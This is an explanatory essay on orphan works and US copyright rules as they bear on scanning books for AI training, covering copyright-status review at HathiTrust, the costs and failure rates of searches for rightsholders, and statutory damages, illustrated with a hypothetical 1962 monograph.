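# Orphan works, copyright reform and the digitisation of books for AI training

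## What orphan works are and why scanning a book needs permission

An orphan work is a work still in copyright whose owner nobody can identify or locate after a reasonable search. Copyright gives the rightsholder (the author, an heir, a publisher, or whoever else holds the relevant right) control over copying for many decades. Anyone who wants to copy a whole book normally needs the rightsholder's permission, and the owner of an orphan work cannot be found to give it. The problem predates the current interest in artificial intelligence. The U.S. Copyright Office (2005), the federal agency that registers copyrights and advises Congress on them, opened an inquiry into whether orphan works were needlessly disappearing from public access. The problem now also affects companies and researchers who build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they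 train these models on enormous collections of text and want much of it to come from books.

*Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (Tarkowski, Keller and colleagues, 2024) explains why books are useful for training AI. A model can learn from their long stretches of connected prose how to sustain an argument or a story over many pages. Books have usually been edited, and library catalogues record their authors and dates more reliably than the web does for its own pages. A collection can also cover centuries, languages and subjects that the web covers thinly, if its books are chosen with that in mind. Few organisations can afford to scan books on a large scale. Google spent an estimated $400 million on its first 25 million or so, about $16 each. Some developers instead used Books3, a dataset of more than 170,000 books that apparently came from a website with no authority to distribute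 all of them.

Most library books are in copyright. Cohen (2024) estimates in *No Happy Medium for Books* that over 100 million books have ever been published. Perhaps 20% are in the public domain, meaning that copyright no longer protects them (or never did) and anyone may copy them, and the other 80% or so are in copyright. These figures are rough guesses. Cohen adds that most in-copyright books are either orphans or out of print, but this combines two groups with quite different legal prospects, and estimates of the orphan share alone vary widely.

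### What counts as an orphan

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Orphan Works and Mass Digitization* (2015) repeats the definition the Office settled on in 2006. A work is an orphan when the law requires the owner's permission to use it, but a prospective user acting in good faith cannot readily identify or locate the owner. The label therefore depends on the search as well as on the book. A careless search does not show that a book is an orphan, and a new database or a reply to a letter may lead to the owner later.

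The second half of the definition excludes public-domain books. If copyright in a 1920 novel has expired, nobody needs the consent of the novelist's heirs, so the novel is not an orphan work even if they can't be traced.

An out-of-commerce book is one that people can no longer buy new through ordinary channels. Libraries, publishers and authors' groups in Europe adopted a similar definition in a 2011 memorandum. The definition depends only on commercial availability, so a book can be out of commerce even when a large publisher knows it owns the rights and is easy to contact. Many orphans are also out of commerce, but a developer who treats every out-of-print title as an orphan will copy books whose owners could easily have been asked for permission.

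A book is not an orphan just because its owner does not reply. Suppose a developer traces a novelist's widow, who owns the copyright, confirms her address, and writes to her three times without an answer. The developer has identified and located the owner, so the book is not an orphan, and her silence is not consent. To the developer, this feels the same as a failed search, which may be why people confuse the two. The U.S. Copyright Office, describing its 2006 findings to Congress, reported that about 40% of the public comments it had received identified no instance of anyone failing to locate an owner. About half described something that it could fairly call an orphan situation.

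### How a book loses its owner

For much of the twentieth century, American copyright law created a record of who claimed the rights to a book. The publisher printed a notice in the book with a name and a year and registered the claim in Washington. Someone then had to renew the copyright after 28 years or lose it. Congress removed these requirements one at a time. The 1976 Copyright Act made registration voluntary, a rule now in the U.S. Code under *Copyright registration in general*. A 1988 statute made the printed notice optional. According to U.S. Copyright Office guidance, a 1992 law made renewal automatic for works first copyrighted between 1964 and 1977. In 1998 Congress added 20 years to the copyright term.

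Congress had respectable reasons to stop making copyright depend on formalities. The old rules took away authors' rights because of technical mistakes, and the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids such conditions. But every formality had also created a record of a name. The Copyright Office defends the changes but accepts that they may make more owners impossible to find.

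Long copyright terms make this worse. Copyright in a newer book generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, so a book that an author publishes at 35 stays protected for 120 years if she lives to 85. For the last 70 of those years, the people entitled to license it will be her descendants.

*Statement of Jule L. Sigall*, given to Congress, lists the usual obstacles to finding a copyright owner: too little information on the copy itself, changes in ownership or in the owner's circumstances, gaps in the available records, and the difficulty of researching existing records. A single book can present several of these obstacles.

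In 1962 the Corliss Press of Cleveland publishes *Canal Towns of Ohio*, a monograph by the historian Harriet Brandvold. Her contract gives Corliss the right to print, publish and sell the work "in book form", and lets her reclaim her rights if the book goes out of print. Corliss registers the copyright in its own name and sells 1,200 copies. By 1973 the book is out of print. Brandvold asks for her rights back, and an editor returns them in a one-paragraph letter. Neither sends a copy to the Copyright Office, since the law lets owners record such transfers but doesn't require it. Corliss closes in 1979. A larger publisher buys part of its list, and most of Corliss's files go to the dump.

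Brandvold files a renewal in 1990, the last year in which she can. If she had forgotten, the book would have entered the public domain at the start of 1991, because automatic renewal does not cover works from 1962. The Copyright Office's guide *Duration of Copyright* explains that renewal adds a second term of 67 years to the first 28, so the book is protected until the end of 2057. Brandvold dies in 1998. Her will does not mention copyrights, but leaves the house to a nephew and everything else to her two daughters. One daughter dies in 2015, and her half passes to her husband and son.

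A developer examining the book today finds a defunct publisher on the title page and in the original registration, and a renewal record with the 1990 address of a woman who died long ago. The publisher that bought part of the Corliss list has no contract on file. The surviving daughter uses a married name, lives in another state, and does not know that she owns half of the copyright. Under US law any co-owner can grant a non-exclusive licence, so the developer needs to find only one of the three co-owners. If a reasonable search finds none of them, *Canal Towns of Ohio* is an orphan work.

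Suppose instead that Brandvold had never asked for her rights back, and that the larger house did have her contract. The developer could write to the publisher, but it would be unclear whether the publisher could grant permission, because neither side was thinking about digital copies in 1961. A federal court in New York considered almost the same wording in *Random House v. Rosetta Books* (2001) and held, at a preliminary stage, that a grant of rights "in book form" did not include e-books. Under contracts like this, a known publisher can hold the print rights to a book while the digital rights belong to heirs nobody can find.

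The pictures raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Brandvold borrowed a dozen photographs from a local newspaper, and each may have a separate copyright and an owner who can't be found. Photographs often carry no name, and the Copyright Office thought in 2006 that they made up a large part of the orphan works problem, possibly most of it. A developer who wants only the words can remove the photographs, but only after scanning the pages they are on.

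### The copies between the shelf and the model

Buying or borrowing a book does not give anyone the right to copy it. US law reserves several acts to the copyright owner. The two that come up most in building a model are reproduction (making copies) and the preparation of derivative works (translations, abridgements and other adaptations). Ash (2018) notes in *Where are all the orphans?*, a study of British libraries and archives, that scanning falls under the reproduction right in the United Kingdom too. The U.S. Copyright Office's May 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training*, covers the later stages. For a printed book, the sequence is roughly as follows:

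| Stage | Copy | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | An image of every page, pictures included | Reproduction |
| Text recognition | A text file of the whole book, which software produces from the images | Reproduction |
| Cleaning and compiling | Corrected and reformatted versions, often several, inside a larger dataset | Reproduction; also derivative works if the developer abridges or rewrites |
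| Training | A copy on fast storage, then brief copies of passages as the model processes them | Reproduction, if the copy lasts long enough |
| Finished model | Any passages the model has memorised | Reproduction, and possibly derivative works |

Developers process the text extensively in the middle stages. The team behind the Pile, a training dataset that included Books3, had to modify its conversion software to keep chapters in order and tables legible. Tarkowski and colleagues describe how a developer then cuts a 900-page book of 400,000 words into about 50 chunks, shuffles them, and breaks the text into tokens, which are often fragments of words. As a result, the model does not process the book from front to back. This does not help the developer legally, because complete copies existed at every stage before the shuffling.

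Most commenters to the Copyright Office, including AI companies, agreed or did not dispute that collecting and preparing the data involves reproduction. Deleting the files afterwards does not undo the reproduction. Cleaning the data can also remove the author's name and the copyright notice. A separate provision of US law restricts removing this information, and without it, later recipients of the dataset lack the first clue to who owns each work.

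The last two rows are more disputed. A copy counts in US law only if it lasts for "more than transitory duration". One federal appeals court found that software loaded into a computer's memory met this test when it stayed there long enough for a technician to diagnose faults. Another found that video data held for no more than 1.2 seconds did not. The passages that a model processes during training might or might not meet the test, depending on the hardware and software, but the answer makes little difference because so many longer-lasting copies have already been made.

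Whether the model's weights contain copies of books matters much more, because if they do, everyone who downloads the model copies those books again. The weights are the long lists of numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. OpenAI told the U.S. Copyright Office that weights only reflect statistical relationships in the training text. But researchers have got models to reproduce passages word for word, and one study found that a model called GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of the Pile. The Office's position is that weights infringe only where the model has retained substantial protected expression from a particular work, and courts have so far reached different results on the complaints before them. Models probably seldom memorise an obscure monograph that appears once in the data, since duplicates are one of the things that encourage memorisation, but the scan and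 the text file are copies whether or not the model memorises the book.

Some copying is lawful without the owner's permission. The US fair use defence lets a court excuse unlicensed copying after weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Text and data mining exceptions, which the European Union and several other jurisdictions have adopted, allow copying for computer analysis, though some apply only if the owner has not opted out. Collective licences let a society of rightsholders license many works in one transaction. An "extended" collective licence also covers owners who never joined, unless they opt out.

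### What an owner who reappears can recover

Where no licence or defence covers the copying, an owner who turns up later can sue. A court can order the infringer to stop, through an injunction, and award the owner's actual damages plus any profits the infringer made from the work. Actual damages for *Canal Towns of Ohio* would be small, because the book has earned nothing in fifty years and the family has lost at most the fee a willing developer would have paid.

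But under the U.S. Code's provision on *Remedies for infringement*, an owner may instead choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. The court sets a sum between $750 and $30,000 for each work, and may go up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. According to the legislative notes printed with the U.S. Code's *Title 17*, one infringer of one work owes a single amount however many times it copied, so all the stages in the table would count once. Because each book is a separate work, the minimum for 100,000 books comes to $75 million and the wilful maximum to $15 billion.

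A court may reduce statutory damages to $200 per work if the infringer had no reason to know that it was infringing. It cannot award statutory damages against nonprofit libraries and archives, or their staff, if they honestly and reasonably believed that their copying was fair use. A company training a commercial model probably could not rely on either rule.

The more important limit is registration. Section 412 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code bars statutory damages and attorney's fees for infringement that began before the owner registered the work, unless the owner registered within three months of publication. The owner of an American work must also register before suing, but registering late does not restore those remedies. Many orphan works are unregistered, particularly those from the years since registration became voluntary. Their owners could still seek an injunction, actual damages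 and the infringer's profits, but they would ordinarily have to pay their own lawyers, so few would sue over a single forgotten book.

*Canal Towns of Ohio*, by contrast, is an American book from 1962 that is still in copyright only because Brandvold renewed it in 1990. Under section 101 of the same title, a renewal counts as registration for the purposes of section 412, so her daughter, son-in-law and grandson can still seek statutory damages. The same holds for other American books published before 1964 that remain in copyright through renewal. Their authors are the most likely to be dead and their publishers the most likely to have closed, so section 412, which protects users of unregistered orphans, does not protect users of these books from some of the owners who are hardest to trace. The chance that any one heir appears may be tiny, but the Copyright Office found in 2006 that even a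 remote risk of liability was enough to make many would-be users leave an orphan alone.

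## Checking whether a book is still in copyright

A developer with a collection of scanned books first has to find out which are still in copyright, since only those can be orphan works. For a book first published in the United States, copyright status depends on the publication date, and often on whether the author or publisher complied with formalities that Congress has since abolished.

### The check for American books

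The reviewer first checks the publication date, which takes little effort because a library catalogue usually lists it. Works published in 1930 entered the US public domain on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Welcome to the Public Domain in 2026*. Anyone in the United States may now copy a book published in 1930 or earlier, and the cut-off moves forward a year every January.

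For a later book, the reviewer looks for a copyright notice near the title page. Before 1978, an American publisher who left out the notice almost always put the book in the public domain at once. From 1978 to February 1989, the owner could fix the omission by registering the book within five years, and since March 1989 the law has not required a notice. Adler, Bonfiglio and colleagues (2016) report in *Finding the Public Domain*, the manual of a copyright review project at the University of Michigan, that about 70% of the state government documents they examined had no notice. Book publishers omitted the notice less often. Wilkin (2017) reports in *How Large Is the “Public Domain”?* that the project cleared only 67 of 5,004 American books from 1932 because they lacked one.

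A book published from 1931 to 1963 with a copyright notice needs a third check, because its owner had to renew the copyright after 28 years. Reviewers usually search the Stanford Copyright Renewal Database, which lists renewals for books published between 1923 and 1963. A matching record shows that the owner renewed. An empty result is harder to interpret, because the search may have missed a renewal. Adler and colleagues advise several searches, with different forms of the author's name and different words from the title. In the Copyright Office's online catalogue, they got about seven results for "Kurt Vonnegut" and about 214 for "Vonnegut Kurt".

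Finally, the reviewer must check that the book is American. Since 1996, US law has restored copyright in many foreign works that had lost it through a missing notice or renewal. To qualify, a published work must have had at least one author who was a national or resident of an eligible foreign country. It must also have first appeared in such a country, with no American edition within 30 days, and still have been in copyright there on the restoration date (1 January 1996 for most countries). Reviewers can look up an author's nationality in an international file of authors' names, but Adler and colleagues found no robust tool for checking the 30-day condition, so they concentrated on the author's nationality and the place of first publication.

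For books first published in the United States, the rules in 2026 come to this:

| Publication date | What to look for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 or earlier | Nothing further | Public domain |
| 1931–1963 | Notice, then renewal | Public domain if either is missing; otherwise in copyright for 95 years from publication |
| 1964–1977 | Notice | Public domain if missing; otherwise in copyright for 95 years from publication |
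| 1978–February 1989 | Notice, then registration within five years | Public domain only if both are missing |
| March 1989 onwards | Nothing further | In copyright |

Works that federal employees wrote as part of their official duties are an exception, since US law gives them no copyright whatever their date.

### One book, three results

*Canal Towns of Ohio*, Harriet Brandvold's 1962 monograph, has a copyright notice from the Corliss Press and a renewal from 1990. If a reviewer finds both, they mark the book as in copyright until the end of 2057. They start searching for an owner only after marking it.

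If Brandvold had not renewed the copyright and the book had no pictures, the reviewer would find a notice, no renewal record, an American author and no earlier foreign edition. The book would then be in the public domain in the United States, and the developer could copy it without looking for the heirs.

If the book includes the dozen photographs that she borrowed from a local newspaper, the missing renewal still frees her text, but it doesn't affect any separate copyright in the pictures. Someone may have renewed one of them, or the issue of the newspaper that first printed it. The Michigan project would mark this version "undetermined" and keep the whole volume closed. A developer who wants only the words could solve this by removing the pictures, but borrowed material can also be text, such as a chapter reprinted from another book.

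If Brandvold had been British and had published the book only in London, US law would have restored its copyright despite the missing renewal, and the book would be protected until the end of 2057.

### Countries that count from the author's death

Most other countries protect a book for the author's life plus a fixed number of years (70 in the United Kingdom). A reviewer there needs to know when the author died, or when the last author died if there were several. Adler and colleagues sometimes found death dates for three of a book's four authors but still had to leave it closed because they could not trace the fourth, who might have written very little of it. Without the date, a developer can't tell whether the book is in the public domain or is a possible orphan. Death dates are hardest to find for authors who left few records, and the heirs of these authors are presumably also the hardest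 to trace.

Libraries deal with this by treating a book as out of copyright once it is so old that its author has almost certainly been dead long enough. The Michigan team set the cutoff at 140 years after publication. A book published in Britain in 1875 by a 20-year-old would still have been in copyright there in 2016 only if the author had lived to 90. HathiTrust, a digital library that research libraries run together, has used a shorter period for readers outside the United States. infoDOCKET's *HathiTrust Provides Sneak Peek of Public Domain Items Opening in January 2022* (2021) reported that it planned to give those readers access to titles from 1896 that month. That is 125 full years after publication. Under either rule, several decades of books are certainly out of copyright in the United States but may still be protected elsewhere.

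Copyright status can also differ between countries that use the same method. A Spanish court held that G. K. Chesterton's works were still in copyright in Spain after they had entered the public domain in his native Britain. A developer who plans to copy or distribute a collection in several countries therefore needs to check the status of its books in each one.

### What large-scale review has found

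The best evidence on how these rules work in practice comes from the Michigan project, which began in 2008 and became HathiTrust's Copyright Review Program. Two reviewers at different libraries independently examine a scan of each book and search the renewal records. If they agree, the system accepts the result; otherwise, an expert decides. Reviewers follow a decision tree and need only a basic knowledge of copyright law. The project also paid the Copyright Office to re-examine samples of its decisions, and Wilkin reports an accuracy rate above 99%.

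By early 2016 the reviewers had examined more than 300,000 American books published from 1923 to 1963. They found that about 50% were in the public domain and about 16% were still in copyright because it had been renewed. The status of more than 30% remained unresolved.

Many of the unresolved books are probably out of copyright too. Borrowed material, mostly pictures, was the main reason more than 46,000 volumes were closed, yet Adler and colleagues counted only 216 renewals for artwork and photographs in 1955 and 256 in 1956. They describe their policy as conservative and accept that other projects may choose differently.

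*U.S. Copyright History 1923–1964* (2019) describes how the New York Public Library converted the Copyright Office's printed catalogues of books into structured data. The library counted about 642,000 registrations, of which owners had renewed about 162,000, or 25%. The other 480,000 books are "probably" in the public domain, with the usual doubts about foreign works and borrowed material. HathiTrust's 16% is a share of all the volumes reviewed, and the renewal rate rises to about 24% among those that reviewers could resolve. Between half and three-quarters of American books from this period are therefore likely to be in the public domain, including everything from 1923 to 1930, which is now out of copyright whether or not anyone renewed it.

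A much higher estimate of the share of books not renewed, 93%, still circulates. It comes from a 1961 Copyright Office study by Barbara Ringer, who reported that owners had renewed only 7% of books registered in the year to June 1932. Wilkin shows that only 13,460 of the 57,065 items Ringer counted as "books" were books in the ordinary sense. Most of the rest were pamphlets, leaflets and contributions to periodicals, which few people would have bothered to renew. *Copyright Renewal of U.S. Books Published in 1932* uses the published records to put the renewal rate for actual books at 26–33%. In HathiTrust's data, the renewed share rises from about 9% of books from 1923 to about 20% of those from 1943, so a developer should not apply one year's rate to the whole period.

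Checking copyright status takes a lot of labour. *HathiTrust Copyright Review Passes 1 Million Milestone* (Price, 2022) reports that the programme passed one million reviewed items in June 2022, with 570,594 found to be in the US public domain. That total includes government documents and books from Britain, Canada and Australia. The news service Knowledgespeak adds that member libraries had contributed more than 80,000 hours of staff time. That is roughly five minutes an item, or some 40 years of full-time work for the million. The full cost is higher, because federal grants paid for part of the project. Adler and colleagues found the work too repetitive for staff to keep up 20 hours a week for long, and they recommend six to ten.

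Spending five minutes on each book costs far less than a lawsuit, but it is still too much for some collections. HathiTrust (2022) said that potentially hundreds of thousands of its volumes remained closed only because nobody had reviewed them. During 2024 the reviewers opened another 27,000 items and found 5,700 to be in copyright, according to HathiTrust's *Public Domain Champions* (2025). Waiting can free more books. Two weeks before the 1930 cut-off passed, the library blog Everybody's Libraries noted that HathiTrust had opened over 20,000 items from that year, many of them through review, and would open over 50,000 more on 1 January. Software could do some of the sorting. The Michigan team suggested first matching catalogue records against the renewal database and setting aside the books that match, which are very likely to be in copyright.

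Libraries can also look for books that are more likely to be out of copyright before they scan. From 2023 to 2025, the University of California, Davis, Cornell, Ohio State, Michigan and Rutgers ran a pilot that sent books on two subjects, Puerto Rico and bees and other insect pollinators, to Google for scanning and then to HathiTrust. UC Davis Library's *Libraries Collaborate on Mass Book Digitization Pilot Project* explains that publications on these subjects from before 1964 are still useful to researchers, and that many were likely to be government documents that are or could be in the public domain. The library says the pilot showed that libraries can select books strategically. This is encouraging for anyone planning a collection, but it doesn't show how many of the chosen books are out of copyright.

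### The cost of a wrong answer

If a reviewer misses a renewal record and clears a book that is still in copyright, the owner can seek statutory damages. If one in a hundred of the roughly 150,000 books that the project had cleared by 2016 were in copyright, the usual minimum of $750 a book would come to about $1.1 million. This estimate, based on the 99% accuracy figure, is pessimistic because some errors are public domain books wrongly marked as in copyright, and few owners would sue. A library can take a book off its website when an owner complains, but a developer would find it much harder to remove the book from a trained model or from copies of a dataset that other people have downloaded.

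Wrongly treating a public-domain book as protected is an easy mistake to overlook because nobody complains about it. A developer who makes it will leave the book out, or will pay for a search for heirs who have nothing to license. If the search fails, the developer will probably count the book as an orphan work, although it isn't one. Estimates of the number of orphan works made without checking renewals will therefore be too high.

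### Harvard's public-domain books

The safest course is to use only books that someone has already cleared. In June 2025 a group based at the Harvard Law School Library released a dataset of such books for AI training, drawn from those that Google had scanned for Harvard since 2006. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, report that they looked up each volume's barcode in HathiTrust's rights database instead of reviewing the books themselves. They kept volumes marked as public domain, as public domain in the United States, or as released by the owner under a waiver of all rights. Out of 1,075,899 volumes this left 983,004 with usable text, or about 242 billion tokens. *Institutional Books* (2026), a follow-up from August 2026, offers a cleaned and annotated version of about 217 billion tokens.

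Any mistakes in HathiTrust's database pass into the dataset, and Cargnelutti and colleagues tell users to make their own legal assessment. This matters most outside the United States, because HathiTrust marks 196,171 of Harvard's volumes, about a fifth of the release, as public domain only in the United States. The first release also came with a non-commercial licence, so a company could not simply use it in a product, even though the books were free of known copyright.

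About 60% of the scanned collection dates from between 1820 and 1920. Only about 2% has a recorded date of 1930 or later, though nearly a third of the volumes have no usable date. Most of the volumes are in Western European languages, with English accounting for about 47%, German for 15% and French for 13%. Arabic and Japanese together make up about 0.5%. Software detected text in 379 languages, but only 17 of them had more than a billion tokens.

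Copyright only partly explains why the collection has so few recent books. HathiTrust lists fewer than 17,000 of the scanned volumes as in copyright, so most of Harvard's more recent books cannot have been in the collection to begin with. The scans include about 12,600 volumes dated to the 1930s, 1940s and 1950s, whereas HathiTrust's reviewers had found some 150,000 American books from 1923 to 1963 to be out of copyright. A developer could make the corpus noticeably more modern by adding those books.

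Few American books published after 1963 have lost their copyright, because they needed no renewal and publishers rarely forgot the notice. Training a model only on public-domain books would still provide long, edited prose and a great deal of history. But the medicine in those books mostly predates antibiotics, and the law mostly comes from statutes that legislatures have since replaced. The texts also contain the racism, sexism and colonial attitudes that Cargnelutti and colleagues warn of. To use books about the past sixty years, the developer will nearly always need an owner's permission or a legal basis for using them without it.

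## How owners are searched for, what it costs and how often it fails

To ask for permission, a developer has to work out who owns the right to copy a book and find a current address for that person or company. Librarians have recorded their attempts to do this for batches of books. *Acquiring Copyright Permission to Digitize and Provide Open Access to Books* (Troll Covey, 2005) describes three attempts at Carnegie Mellon University to get permission to put books online. *Seeking New Landscapes* (Stratton, 2011) describes an attempt, made for the British Library, to clear the rights to 140 English-language books published between 1870 and 2010. A developer would look for the same people in the same places, although neither library was training a model.

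### Where each step breaks down

The search starts with the title page or the library's catalogue record of the book. Both give the author and publisher as they were at publication, which is often too little to identify anyone today. Stratton worked only from catalogue records, because a mass digitisation project could not inspect every book. Some records left out people who might hold rights. One listed Malcolm Saville as the author of a 1978 guide to Winchelsea Church. A society of Saville's admirers put the library in touch with his grandson, who managed the estate and had never heard of the guide. The local canon then mentioned that Saville had revised an older book by Gertrude Leigh, and the grandson decided he could not give permission unless her estate agreed too. The canon also wrote that the parish held the copyright. The study ended before anyone had settled who owned the rights.

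Information in the book itself can help a searcher find the copyright owner. Erin Rhodes, who did most of the searching at Carnegie Mellon, noticed that one author had been a professor at City College in New York. She phoned a librarian there, who helped her find the author's daughter. The daughter passed on the address of her mother, who owned the copyright and gave permission.

Registries are the next place to look. For an older American book, the renewal record names whoever claimed the copyright 28 years after publication, but that person may since have died or transferred it. Carnegie Mellon once asked the U.S. Copyright Office to search for seven titles. The Office charged $150, took 15 weeks and found one of them. Britain has no copyright register. Trade databases list publishers by ISBN, the number that identifies an edition of a book. But ISBNs only came into general use around 1970,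 and just 24 of Stratton's 140 books had one.

The publisher is usually the most direct route to an author, even if it no longer holds any rights. To trace publishers, Stratton found web searches, Wikipedia's articles on company takeovers and Companies House, the UK's register of companies, more useful than printed trade directories. This step fails when a firm has closed without a successor, and it can fail even when the firm is thriving. Carnegie Mellon several times had to fax a publisher the title page of a book that the publisher denied having published. One university press offered to list all its out-of-print books if the library would work out which ones the press still held the rights to, because checking for itself meant going through paper files. Self-published books often name a printer where the publisher's name would normally appear, and Stratton's team located none of the printers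 in her sample.

Author societies hold addresses for their members, but most people who write one local history or technical manual never join. Stratton sent four British writers' organisations a list of 74 authors she could not trace or whose dates of death she could not find. The Society of Authors had records for six of them but no usable contact details, another organisation could not help, and two did not reply in time. The Publishers Licensing Society suggested leads for three of 20 missing publishers, but none worked. Carnegie Mellon did better with the Authors Registry in New York, which found addresses for about half of 25 authors or estates at $2.50 each. A standard guide for college libraries had recommended their books, so these authors were probably easier to find.

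If the author has died, the searcher has to look for the estate. The WATCH File, a database at the University of Texas, lists contacts for writers' copyrights, though Stratton found some of them out of date. Otherwise, the searcher has to trace the author's relatives. For a 1931 pamphlet on Irish forestry by Bulmer Hobson, the library found a web page saying he had moved in with his daughter in the 1960s, and it reached her after a few calls. She and her husband did not know who owned the copyright. Hobson's will had left everything to his daughter and son without mentioning his writings, and the son had since died, leaving a will that did not mention them either. The couple referred the library to a grandson, who had not replied by the time the study ended.

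Wills are often the only documents that connect a dead author to living copyright owners, because copyright normally passes with the rest of an estate if the will does not mention it. Stratton did not search for wills. The European guidelines on diligent search that she consulted listed probate records last among many sources, and she judged that paying for copies and tracing families through two or three generations would not be feasible for a mass digitisation project.

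This decision would change the result for *Canal Towns of Ohio*, Harriet Brandvold's 1962 monograph. The title page, the copyright records and the publisher that bought part of the Corliss list don't lead to the current owner, and a historian with one small book is unlikely to appear in an authors' database. A search like Stratton's would probably end there, with the book counted as an orphan work. But the 1998 probate file should name both daughters, and a developer who read it might find the surviving one within a day or two. She could then license the book, and it would no longer be an orphan work.

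### What a search costs

Stratton's searches took an average of four hours per book, including checking copyright status, identifying and locating the owners, and asking them for permission. She calculates that one researcher would need more than 1,000 years to do the same for 500,000 books. A developer with 100,000 books would need 400,000 hours, which would cost $10 million at $25 an hour for staff. That is $100 a book, about six times what Google is thought to have spent on scanning one. Most of these searches would not lead to permission. The British Library tried to clear 102 of its books and got permission for 17.

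The costs of Carnegie Mellon's two attempts look very different, partly because Troll Covey gives them per permission obtained. For a random sample of 277 in-copyright titles, which staff worked on between 1999 and 2001, she estimates about $200 for each of 66 permissions, which works out to about $48 per title in the sample. The second attempt, on a donated collection of fine and rare books, cost $78 per permission, or about $40 for each of the 284 titles in copyright. The figures for both attempts leave out her own time and other overheads.

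For the third attempt, the Million Book Project, the library wrote to 364 publishers and asked permission to include all their out-of-print books, rather than asking title by title. By early 2005, 84 had agreed to include at least some titles, an estimated 52,900 in total, and the cost per title had fallen to 69 cents. That figure is for owners who are easy to find. The library had dropped some publishers early in the project, and it mostly did not pursue authors who had regained their rights, because each would add only a book or two.

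In November 2004 Troll Covey presented these figures to lobbyists for the American Library Association, who told her that 69 cents would not persuade Congress that permission was prohibitively expensive, but $78 might. They all agreed that evidence for policymakers should come from title-by-title requests, because libraries normally digitise particular collections. This is reasonable for a library that wants to put a special collection online, but a developer who wants many good modern books, and doesn't mind which ones, is closer to the position of the Million Book Project.

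Stratton also describes two European cases from Anna Vuopala's 2010 assessment for the European Commission. The UK National Archives spent two years and £35,000 trying to clear the rights to 1,114 old wills for its website, or about £31 each, and could not identify the owners of 385. An Austrian university library spent €150,000 digitising 200,000 dissertations and estimated that clearing the rights would cost 20 to 50 times as much, or €15 to €37.50 per dissertation. The library never cleared the rights, so the estimate is untested.

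Software can reduce the staff time that some of this takes. Alongside her manual search, Stratton tested ARROW, a system that checked library catalogues, lists of books in print and the records of licensing societies in several European countries. It took less than five minutes of staff time per title. Price (2011), in *New Report from EU*, reported the news under a headline about the "electronic clearance of orphan works", which overstates what ARROW could do. It could process only 101 of the 140 books. Its results matched the manual search on the copyright status of 51% of them, and 69% after later improvements. It wrongly marked an 1874 concordance to Shakespeare as in copyright because it treated Lord Alfred Douglas, who had once owned the library's copy and died in 1945, as a co-author. The two methods agreed on whether the library could digitise the book in 92% of cases, so ARROW was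 useful for sorting. But it could only return names that were already in its databases, which seldom included the heirs of obscure authors.

### Why the estimates differ

Two much larger estimates often appear beside these results. Vuopala estimated that Europe had at least 3 million orphan books, based on questionnaire replies from 22 cultural institutions (Knowledgespeak, *Three million orphan books in Europe, says European Commission report*). Mises Wiki's *Orphan works*, a secondary source, gives the 3 million as 13% of all in-copyright books. Wilkin (2011), who directed HathiTrust at the time, suggested in *Bibliographic Indeterminacy and the Scale of Problems and Opportunities* that the library already held more than 2.5 million orphan works, over 800,000 of them American.

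| Source | Books covered | Time or cost | Owner not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troll Covey, random sample | 277 titles in copyright | About $48 a title | 19% of titles |
| Troll Covey, rare books | 284 titles in copyright | About $40 a title | 13% of titles |
| Stratton | 140 titles, in and out of copyright | 4 hours a title | 31% of titles |
| Vuopala | Europe, from 22 institutions' replies | No single figure | At least 3 million books |
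| Wilkin | HathiTrust's collection | No search | More than 2.5 million books |

Wilkin called his figure speculation and opened his paper by saying that research libraries had little reliable data on the rights in their books. His estimate of 2.5 million orphans in one American digital library in 2011 is also hard to reconcile with Vuopala's estimate of 3 million for the whole of Europe. Either hers is far too low or his is too high. Vuopala presented hers as a minimum, so the two do not strictly contradict each other, but neither came from searching for the owners of millions of books.

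The percentages vary partly because they are shares of different totals. Stratton's 43 orphans were 31% of all her books, but 43% of the 100 that were or might have been in copyright. Research Professional News (2011) reported a British Library estimate that orphans were some 40% of its collection. That is closer to Stratton's 43%, although it is worded as a share of the whole collection, like her 31%. Counting publishers instead of books also changes the result. In Carnegie Mellon's rare books project, almost a third of the publishers were missing, but they accounted for only 13% of the titles. *Testing the barriers to digital libraries* seems to describe the university's earlier random sample, and gives the share of missing addresses as about 16% instead of 19%. Its total appears to include books that Troll Covey left out because other people owned the rights to the pictures or other parts.

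How doubtful cases are counted matters even more. For 22 of Stratton's 43 orphans, nobody could establish when the author had died, so some of those books may well be in the public domain and not orphans. Only 21 of the orphans were definitely in copyright, about 26% of the 80 books with that status. She also counted a book as an orphan if a possible owner did not reply and she was unsure that she had the right person. Two of her orphans came from publishers that had become part of the same large international company, which did not answer before the study closed but could perhaps have settled both cases by checking its files.

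The orphan rate also depends on which books are sampled. Stratton took ten from each decade, whereas most libraries have far more books from recent decades than from the 1880s. Her random draw produced so many pamphlets and reports from clubs, churches and companies that she adjusted it to include enough commercial publishers, which probably lowered the orphan rate. Even so, about half of her orphans were self-published or came from printers and small presses. Five of the ten books from the 1980s were orphans, and none of the ten came from a mainstream publisher. With only 140 books in the sample, chance alone could also move the 31% orphan rate by about eight percentage points in either direction. Carnegie Mellon's random sample was more recent, with two-thirds of its titles from 1970 or later. The team could not find the publishers of most of the books from the 1920s, but had this problem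 with few of the books from 1980 onwards.

Much of this research estimates how many *potential* orphans there are in particular collections, as the Berkeley Digital Library Copyright Project told the Copyright Office. A developer can use it to predict which books will be difficult, but it would be a mistake to apply 31%, or any other single rate, to a different collection.

### Michigan's list of supposed orphans

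In 2011 the University of Michigan Library announced that it would look for the owners of in-copyright books in HathiTrust, publish the titles for which it found nobody, and wait 90 days for owners to come forward. If none did, its students, staff and visitors would be able to read the books online. Several other universities said they would do the same. The first list, published that summer, had fewer than 200 possible orphan works.

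On 12 September the Authors Guild, the main American writers' organisation, joined other authors' groups and individual writers in suing HathiTrust and several universities. The Guild then started looking for the people on the list. Within two days it had found J. R. Salamanca, a retired professor living in Maryland whose 1958 novel *The Lost Country* was the basis for an Elvis Presley film. The Guild and its supporters soon traced other owners, some with simple web searches. On 16 September the library suspended the plan, saying that its process was flawed and the list contained serious errors, and it never released the books.

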